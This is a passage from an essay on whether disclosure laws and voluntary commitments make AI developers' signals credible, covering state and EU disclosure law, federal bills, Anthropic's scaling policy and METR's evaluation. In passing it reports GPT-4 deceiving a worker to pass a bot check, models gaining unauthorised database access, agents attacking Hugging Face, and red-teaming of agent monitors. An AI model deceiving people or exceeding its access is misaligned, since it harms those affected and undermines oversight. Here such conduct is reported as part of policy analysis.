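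Two open states can also confuse each other. In 1898 Britain and France nearly fought over Fashoda, on the Upper Nile. Newspapers in both countries reported unauthorised opinions and gave more space to threats than to conciliatory remarks. Finel and Lord think the crisis might never have happened without this publicity, and that officials contained it by keeping up secret talks until France accepted a humiliating defeat. In his 2001 book, Schultz treats the crisis as a success for open politics, because the British opposition's support for the government helped show France that Britain's threat was genuine. Both accounts could be right, since publicity may have worsened the quarrel and also shown which side would give way.

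Finel and Lord's seven cases are enough to show that openness can make a crisis worse, but not how often it does. They looked only at disputes that had already become crises, so they would have missed any that openness settled earlier. Suppose 100 disputes between closed states lead to 50 crises, 10% of which end in war, while 100 disputes between open states lead to 20 crises, 20% of which end in war. Someone who studied only the crises would conclude that openness doubles the risk of war, even though the open states fought four wars and the closed states five. Lord later wrote that transparency is, on balance, good for international politics, though unlikely to be an easy route to peace.

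Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min (2019) analysed over 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 to see what changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Soviet actions changed it most, and private statements changed it more than public ones, which were noisier. The evidence is about how an open government judged a closed one, so it doesn't directly test what a free press adds. It does count against the idea that publicity by itself makes a statement more convincing.

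### Garbled messages from inside the government

In *Lost in Transmission* (2025), Casler and Jost argue that a government's own officials can distort its leader's message to a rival. The leader decides what to say, but diplomats, soldiers and other officials word the message, deliver it and act on it. If they don't know what the leader intends, or want something else, the rival receives a different message from the one the leader meant. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, American officials received sharply contradictory cables from the Kremlin within days of each other.

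Casler and Jost compare India in two crises, using archives from six countries. In 1962 India's rules kept its leaders and officials from exchanging information regularly. Its signals to China during their border dispute were noisy, which they think led Beijing to misjudge India and contributed to the war. India then reformed its institutions, and in the 1965 crisis with Pakistan its officials conveyed the leadership's messages much more faithfully. This made it easier for the two sides to understand each other at the Tashkent summit the following year. India and Pakistan still fought a war in 1965, so clear communication did not guarantee peace.

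India was a democracy in both crises, so democracy can't explain the difference. But India also faced a different rival in the second crisis, and Lal Bahadur Shastri had replaced Jawaharlal Nehru as prime minister. With only two crises, it is hard to be sure how much the reforms mattered.

Casler and Jost call institutions "open" when leaders and officials talk to each other regularly, whether or not the public can listen. A government could be open in this sense while publishing nothing, or lack this openness despite having a free press. Laws that force a government to publish more would not by themselves make its officials agree on what they are saying.

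### Polarisation and unreliable media

Most of this evidence comes from a time when a few newspapers and broadcasters reported the news. Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Information Disorder and Global Politics*, argue that democracies may since have lost some of whatever advantage they had. They use "information disorder" to mean a media environment in which anyone can publish cheaply, false stories spread fast, and algorithms promote whatever provokes the strongest reaction.

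Voters who see different versions of a crisis may not agree that their leader backed down, and the leader can invent a reason for backing down. Morse and Pratt expect this to weaken accountability and therefore the credibility of democratic threats. They think autocracies are less vulnerable because they already control much of what their citizens see. Autocracies can also spread false stories in democracies more easily than democracies can in autocracies.

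The claim that information disorder weakens signalling is mostly a prediction so far. Morse and Pratt say that researchers have little evidence about how false information affects governments' decisions in a crisis, and they cite studies in which fake news hardly changed people's opinions. Governments also have intelligence services and need not rely on social media. The experiment by Evers and his colleagues offers some reassurance that partisans still punish empty threats, but everyone in it read the same account of what the president had done, which information disorder makes less likely outside an experiment.

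### How strong is the first premise?

Premise 1 is that open institutions make a government's signals believable. The historical record does not support this as a general rule. Schultz found a moderate advantage for democracies, but later researchers found none when they used a list of actual threats or corrected the older data. The 80% used as an illustration in the discussion of the five premises would be too high for this one.

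There is better support for the more modest claim that openness makes some signals believable in some circumstances. The theory behind it is sound, voters disapprove of broken threats and promises, and rivals sometimes pay attention to opposition parties. A case for AI disclosure could rest on this claim, but its supporters would have to show that those circumstances apply.

For openness to improve signalling, the rival has to know whose words express policy, which Nasser didn't in May 1967. It also helps if the information concerns something that has already happened. A foreign government's count of the warships in a harbour will probably still be right next month, but what it reads about a cabinet's disagreements may be out of date by the next meeting. The source must also stand to lose something by misleading people, because otherwise publishing a statement spreads it more widely without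 making it more credible.

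## What must frontier developers disclose today, and to whom?

Premise 2 of the argument is that disclosure laws put AI developers, and their governments, under institutions like those that make a democracy's signals believable. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had each enacted a disclosure law. All four laws require companies to publish some information about their most powerful models, mostly at release. None requires a company to announce that a training run has begun or to explain publicly why it released or withheld a model.

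California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315. Most of that law also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the rest later, according to the legal publication WSGR Data Advisor. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission can fine their developers from August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply.

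| Law | Trigger | Published | Sent only to a regulator | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; report at each release | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
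| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a list of registered developers | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus redacted audit reports | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | As in New York |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training above 10^25 operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Summary of training content; where needed, summaries of the safety framework and risk report | Notice that a model will cross the threshold; full framework and risk report; incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

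### What California makes companies publish

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) was the model for the other two state laws. Its threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning. If a company used 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to fine-tune it, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would apply. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

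A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. The legislature tied the main report on each model to external deployment, though it could have required a public notice when training starts. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly so that they can test or develop it doesn't count as external deployment.

Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework that applies to all their frontier models. In it, the company must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The company must also describe how it reviews risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The public can therefore learn how the company makes such decisions, but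 not what it decided about a particular model or why.

A large developer, rather than the state, decides what its framework promises, and it can be fined for breaking those promises. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A foreign government reading the published framework could therefore be relying on a promise that the developer dropped several weeks earlier.

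A smaller developer must issue a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report contains basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps it took to follow its framework. It need not disclose when it trained the model, how much computing power it used, or what it plans to train next.

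SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A large developer must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban covers remarks in interviews as well as the required documents, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

These disclosures have features that Israel's public debate in May 1967 lacked. A transparency report comes from the company itself, so a rival knows whose position it represents. It mostly describes tests that have already happened, and a large developer can be fined for lying in it, though the fine may be too small to matter to such a company. So a reader has some reason to believe the report, even though it covers only some of what a rival would want to know.

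The ban on false statements has the same limitation. If a company falsely announced that it had paused its next training run, the statement would be about its plans and arguably not about catastrophic risk. The ban might therefore do nothing to make such an announcement more believable to a rival deciding whether to speed up its own work. The ban also doesn't require a company to say anything about the run.

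The definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap for foreign governments, because it excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It otherwise covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The statute also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Chinese officials who feared that the Pentagon would use a commercial model for cyberattacks shouldn't expect a transparency report to address that fear.

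Companies may also redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### What only the state sees

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need to see them.

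Reports of critical safety incidents are also exempt from public records law. The office will not publish individual reports, but from January 2027 it must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated summary each year. The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

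Even the state may not hear about some incidents that would interest a rival. The theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and nobody was hurt, the company would normally have no duty under SB 53 to report it. Loss of control over a model also counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is injured, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

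Some of these gaps have become more important since the law passed. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), notes that AI models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Such an intrusion could be serious and still fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident if it injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage.

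The state can also get information from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It doesn't give them the same protection for talking to journalists.

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and released it without a transparency report would be breaking the law but would face no fine under it. Outsiders might not know that the company was covered, because they can't easily measure how much computing power it used. The legislature seems to have recognised this problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders could verify them.

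### How New York and Illinois go further

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) keeps most of California's text but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A large developer must also describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, whereas California requires it to describe only how it approaches them.

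New York comes closest among the states to requiring notice before training. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not any particular model or training run. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes or the model gets a new owner.

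New York will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list could alert rivals to a company that had been working quietly, but it would reveal nothing about the progress of a company already known to be building frontier models. The state's new AI office, in the Department of Financial Services, could change this without another statute, because it may consider further reporting and publication rules.

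Illinois also requires incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement before development. Companies there must renew the statement every year. The state's main addition is an annual audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to check their compliance.

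Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework begin on 1 January 2028. An auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. It reports whether the company substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses internal controls. The audit covers the ban on misleading statements as well as the framework, so the auditor has to consider whether the company told the truth.

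The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A foreign government would then have a regular public assessment by someone who has seen the evidence and doesn't work for the developer. California provides no such assessment. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it may not tie payment to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can make the auditor read sensitive documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

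Other states are preparing for audits but do not yet require them. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures enacted in 2026, one to develop standards for auditors and one to create a public register of them. Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing system.

The three state laws may affect companies well beyond those states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggests that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If so, a company based in Texas might publish an audit that only Illinois requires. But a state can't make a Chinese developer that does no business there publish anything.

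### Why telling Brussels is different from telling the public

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, meaning that it could do serious harm across the European market. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model before training is finished.

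This is the closest any of the four laws comes to requiring notice of a training run, but the company notifies a regulator rather than the public. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep a public list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but doesn't require it to add a model during training. The Commission could therefore know about a run for months before Beijing or a rival company learned of it from any official source. A model that a company uses only internally may fall outside the Act.

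Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content when it releases the model. The only exception is for models on the market before August 2025, whose developers have until August 2027. The summary is useful to copyright owners who want to know whether the developer used their work. A rival can also learn more about training from it than from a Californian transparency report, though a description of data sources is poor evidence of what the model can do.

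Companies that sign the Code of Practice's safety chapter also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. They have to justify why they consider the risks acceptable and describe how they decided to go ahead. The public gets only summaries of the framework and the report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, though the Act still applies to the company.

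Under the code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if nobody is hurt. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A signatory would therefore have to tell Brussels about a stolen model that it might not have to report to California.

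### What the public would learn about one model

Suppose a large developer, already known to be building frontier models, starts a training run in January and finishes it in March. Its engineers use the model internally from April, and the company releases it in September.

In January, a reader in Beijing could look up the company's safety framework and, once New York's law is in effect, find the company on the state's list. Neither would show that the training run had started. The Commission might receive a confidential notice around this time if the company planned to sell the model in Europe. Between April and September, the company would send California summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, but the public couldn't see these summaries. The transparency report would appear in September, eight months after training began.

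If the company decided in August not to release the model, it would not have to publish a transparency report. It might have held the model back because the model was dangerous, disappointing, or more valuable as a tool for the company's own researchers. Outsiders couldn't tell from the official record which reason applied, or whether the model had ever existed.

This matters for reassurance because a company that withholds a dangerous model gives up revenue, and that sacrifice can reassure a rival only if the rival knows about it. The company could announce its decision voluntarily, and California's ban on false statements would then make the announcement slightly more credible. If the company said it had withheld the model because the model could help someone make a biological weapon, that would be a statement about catastrophic risk, and the company could be fined if it had made the claim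 up.

### What companies publish in practice

Frontier developers were publishing safety frameworks before California required it. The California Legislature acknowledged this in SB 53 but found that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. A law can help outsiders compare companies even if it mostly requires what the better ones already do.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index measured disclosure just before SB 53 took effect. Researchers at Stanford and other universities published it that December, scoring 13 companies out of 100 on how much they revealed about building their models, the models themselves and how people used them. The average was 40, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

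Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, which added new indicators and covered some companies for the first time. The scores also combine facts that matter to different people. A company could gain points by explaining where its data came from without revealing to a foreign government whether its next model was nearly finished. So IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that a rival could predict IBM's next move, let alone those of the companies with the most powerful models.

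A company could comply fully with SB 53 and still disclose little about most of these subjects. The transparency report need not state the amount of computing power used or describe the training data, though a separate California law requires some documentation of training data when a developer releases a generative AI system to the public. A higher score in a later edition would therefore be weak evidence that SB 53 had worked, unless the improvement was in areas the law covers, such as risk assessment.

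Ziosi and colleagues judge SB 53 mainly by whether it gives policymakers better evidence. They describe its approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. The first part is working in that the law requires companies to write and publish these disclosures. Checking the claims requires people with the necessary skill and access, and Ziosi and colleagues think California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

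They also consider several questions about applying the law unresolved, including how detailed a safety framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The answers will also affect foreign readers. If California accepts a framework in which a company promises only "appropriate" tests, the company can claim to have kept its word almost whatever it does, much as a leader can after making a vague threat. Violations are easier to detect when the framework names the tests and the results that would stop a release.

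Writers at Carnegie think California will have to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research, which could greatly speed up progress. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and these assessments may cover some automated research. But developers don't have to publish how much of their research AI is doing, so a rival that underestimated the amount could be surprised by how soon a developer's next model arrived.

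### What Congress might add

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. It also finds that lawmakers elsewhere are beginning to agree on requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks. By late 2026, members of Congress were proposing rules that went much further.

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which two Republicans proposed in July with Democratic support, resembled the state laws. Its requirements included model cards (documents describing a model and its tests), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would have set national standards so that rules did not vary by state. Representative Lori Trahan's later revision would leave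 stronger state laws in place.

By 4 December the FRONTIER bill had two rivals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards, while MONITOR would require a company to get approval before releasing a model.

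The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Officials would then be present during the months when, under current state laws, they see only summaries of the company's own assessments. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, the bill would also require safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, and would allow states to adopt stronger protections.

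All three bills emphasize giving someone the power to stop a company more than the state laws do. This emphasis fits the informational argument less well than the view that democracies keep the peace by constraining their leaders. A foreign government might still find the power reassuring if it could see officials use it, for example if the Commerce Department publicly blocked a release. It would learn much less from an unpublished evaluation.

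The SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. Publishing the limits would let a rival compare a company's progress with them, whereas confidential limits might slow the company down without the rival knowing it had reason to slow down too.

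Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. That is a year before the Illinois audit requirement begins. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost immediately.

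## Do AI developers face anything like voters, an opposition and a free press?

A law can make a company publish a document, but a rival still has to decide whether to believe it. In Fearon's and Schultz's theories, a rival believes a democratic government because voters can remove its leaders and an opposition can expose them. Siegel would add that journalists don't take orders from the government. Premise 2 holds that disclosure laws put AI developers in a similar position, which requires someone to do for a company what voters, opposition parties and reporters do for a government.

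How well anyone can act as voters, an opposition or a free press for an AI company depends on what they can see, whether they gain by contradicting the company and whether they can punish it. The table gives a rough answer for each group that might fill one of these roles.

| In a democracy | Nearest counterpart | Sees what happens before release? | Gains by contradicting the company? | Can punish? |
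|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Customers | No | Rarely | Yes, by leaving |
| Voters | Investors | Partly | Sometimes, where money is at stake | Yes, by selling or suing |
| Voters | Staff | Much of it | Rarely, if they own shares | Yes, by resigning |
| Voters | Regulators and courts | What the law lets them see | Somewhat | Yes, for breaking the law |
| Opposition | Rival developers | Very little | Yes | Yes, by taking customers |
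| Opposition | Outside evaluators | What the company agrees to show | Somewhat | No |
| Opposition | Whistleblowers | Much of it | Usually they lose by it | Only through others |
| Free press | Journalists and researchers | Little, apart from leaks | Yes | Only through others |

### Customers, investors and staff

A developer that cares only about money will keep a promise if breaking it would cost more than it brings in. Let g be what the developer gains by breaking the promise, a the audience cost, and d the chance that the audience finds out. The developer keeps the promise only if d × a > g. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that pausing for six months would cost a company $2 billion in sales. If customers would take away $1 billion of business over a broken promise, and have an even chance of hearing about it, the expected penalty is $500 million. That is far less than the $2 billion gain,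 so a rival should expect the company to carry on training.

With customers, both d and a are likely to be small. Customers see the product but little of the work that comes before it, and someone who pays for programming help may get a better service from the company that didn't pause. Voters who elect a reckless leader may have to fight in the resulting war, whereas a reckless AI developer could harm anyone, including people who never bought anything from it.

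Investors may be worse than no audience at all for promises of restraint, because a pause costs them money and they may punish the company for keeping its word. But their presence can make a developer's other claims harder to exaggerate. A developer wants investors to think its models are improving fast and regulators to think everything is under control. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats companies, workers, governments and universities as parts of one system through which signals spread. When investors and regulators read the same statement, the company can't easily exaggerate in both directions. Ramsay's opposition party has the same difficulty when voters and a foreign rival are both listening.

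Staff know the most and are hard to replace, but they may not use their power to enforce promises. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had his job back. The employees used their power against the board that was trying to punish him, perhaps because many owned shares they hoped to sell and the board had given them little explanation.

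Regulators and courts can punish only violations of the law, and California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would hardly change the sum above.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, had just published a CSET study of how companies and governments can make their promises believable. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal by when the sender bears the cost.

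Suppose a restaurant owner wants people to believe his kitchen is clean. He could offer $1,000 to any customer who finds a cockroach, which is *tying hands*, because he pays only if he fails to keep his word. He could build a glass wall between the kitchen and the dining room, a *sunk cost* that he can't recover whatever he does later. He could promise to pay for an inspection every month, an *installment cost* that he will keep paying for as long as he continues the inspections. Or he could buy an expensive dishwasher that saves water, a *reducible cost*, because he pays at the start and can recover some of the money through lower water bills.

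The CSET study's AI examples are public commitments to test models (tying hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), continuing checks on data-centre chips (installment costs) and work on models whose reasoning people can interpret (reducible costs).

These costs don't always separate sincere developers from insincere ones. A reckless developer might build an excellent testing facility because testing also improves its products. Any cost that a law imposes on everyone has the same problem. If every developer has to pay for the same report, paying for it can't show a rival which of them would have been careful anyway, although its contents still might.

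Foreign readers may also misjudge the cost of a signal. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments or companies in other countries. For example, an official abroad might see a three-month delay as restraint when an engineer would see it as an ordinary software problem.

### GPT-4's system card and the delayed release of Claude

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied their scheme to two decisions from the early days of chatbots. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a "system card", a long account of the model's risks. The card was candid, reporting, for instance, that during a test the model had told a human worker it had poor eyesight so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

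Imbrie and his co-authors thought the card was useful to researchers but did less to convince people that OpenAI was committed to safety. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier, and competitors had been rushing out products ever since. This rush affected readers' opinion of the company more than the card's frankness did.

Their other example was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic could have released Claude before ChatGPT appeared, but it waited until another company had put out a similarly capable product. The CSET authors counted the revenue Anthropic might have earned by launching earlier as an installment cost, and thought the delay made its commitment to safety more credible.

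Critics objected that people at OpenAI apparently knew about Claude anyway. One suspected, with about 30% confidence, that a demonstration of Claude had encouraged OpenAI to build ChatGPT. If he was right, the delay failed to prevent a race. The delay could still have been a sincere signal, because Anthropic gave up the sales whether or not the secret got out. The leak may even have strengthened the signal by letting a rival see the sacrifice.

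The bigger problem is that such a signal can go out of date. The critique described in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models it described as being at the frontier, including Claude 3 Opus. Holding back Claude in 2022 was decent evidence of what Anthropic wanted at the time, but competitors couldn't infer from it what the company would do once it had more customers and higher costs.

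### What did it cost Anthropic to withdraw a promise?

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safety measures each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

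This was a clear example of tying hands, because Anthropic had told the public in writing what it would do, and critics could hold it to the text.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) without the commitment to pause. The policy begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out a safety roadmap and a system of risk reports, including rules for outside review. An appendix covers commitments related to Anthropic's competitors.

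When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. It said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. PC Gamer's headline gives a blunter reason, that a pause was "basically pointless" when everybody else was "blazing ahead".

This argument has some merit, because nobody would be safer if Anthropic stopped and a less careful company took its place. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. Critics replied that if the promise had always depended on what other companies did, Anthropic could have said so in writing at the time, and that readers had reasonably taken it to be unconditional.

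Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, blamed the whole industry. He told Axios, for *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

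It is harder to find anyone who penalized Anthropic. About a week after the change, Axios reported that Claude had topped Apple's download charts. Customers were apparently rewarding the company for standing up to the Pentagon in a separate dispute, so we can't tell from the charts how they would have reacted to the new policy alone. But any penalty was too small to keep Claude from the top. By November the company was preparing what could be the biggest sale of shares to the public in history, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

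Some of the damage probably fell on other developers. If observers conclude that no AI company's promises are worth anything, a more reliable company loses credibility too. In Guisinger and Smith's account, voters can restore their country's reputation by replacing the leader who bluffed, but nobody can vote Anthropic out to restore the reputation of AI developers.

This is only one case, and two things should have softened the reaction. Anthropic announced the change openly and gave its reasons, and in survey experiments presidents lose less support for backing down if they explain why. It also made the change before the promise required it to pause. Secretly refusing to pause when required might have damaged it more. Still, the case looks more like a commitment problem than a failure of information. Rivals could read exactly what Anthropic had promised, but that didn't stop the company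 from changing its mind once the promise became inconvenient, and by 8 July it was on version 3.4 of the policy.

### Rivals, whistleblowers and reporters

Schultz's mechanism depends on someone who knows what the company knows and has a reason to contradict it. Rival developers have a reason, because they want the company's customers, but they can see little of its unreleased work, and readers are right to be suspicious of a competitor's complaints. Rivals may also prefer to stay silent about practices they share. If one company is using AI to speed up its research in a worrying way, the others are probably trying to do the same.

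Whistleblowers know more, but they usually lose by speaking up because they risk their salaries, shares and friendships. SB 53 also gives them less protection if they go to a newspaper.

Journalists gain by contradicting AI companies, and sometimes they do it well. But Chan and Huamani, who cover AI for the Associated Press, point out that most of the details about AI and its risks have come from the companies themselves. Potter and Baum have a similar worry about reporters who depend on officials for foreign news. Academic researchers can test a model once it is on the market, but they learn little from this about the one still in training.

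In September 2026 Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, made a similar complaint in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*. It said outside evaluators typically tested only the finished model, shortly before release. It gave the example of an attack that OpenAI's own autonomous systems carried out on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Apollo argued that testing the finished model couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It proposed putting evaluators inside the company, with the same access as employees.

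### METR contradicts its host

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to staff from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Like Access* (Akinai, 2026) reports that the six evaluators can use nearly the same internal tools as the company's risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

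In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators would see that information and tell the public what they concluded. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

METR already had a record of criticising Anthropic. In March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring AI agents, and METR reported finding several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research, and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too badly framed to provide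 much evidence.

The next risk report, in August, contained a more specific claim for METR to check. In the published version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

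The public sentence could be literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But Chan and Huamani report that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

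A foreign reader can learn from both halves of that verdict. Because METR has criticised Anthropic before, its agreement about the level of risk carries more weight than it would from an evaluator that always agreed, which resembles Schultz's confirmatory effect. METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, had a similar effect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's report led many people to expect faster progress, and wonders why they hadn't already believed the companies. An obvious reason to doubt Anthropic's own claims is that it has products and shares to sell.

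### What the redactions removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Readers therefore had to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

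The published evidence leaves the size of the speed-up uncertain. Brinsa reports that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team settled on about two, partly because of evidence that outsiders can't see. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

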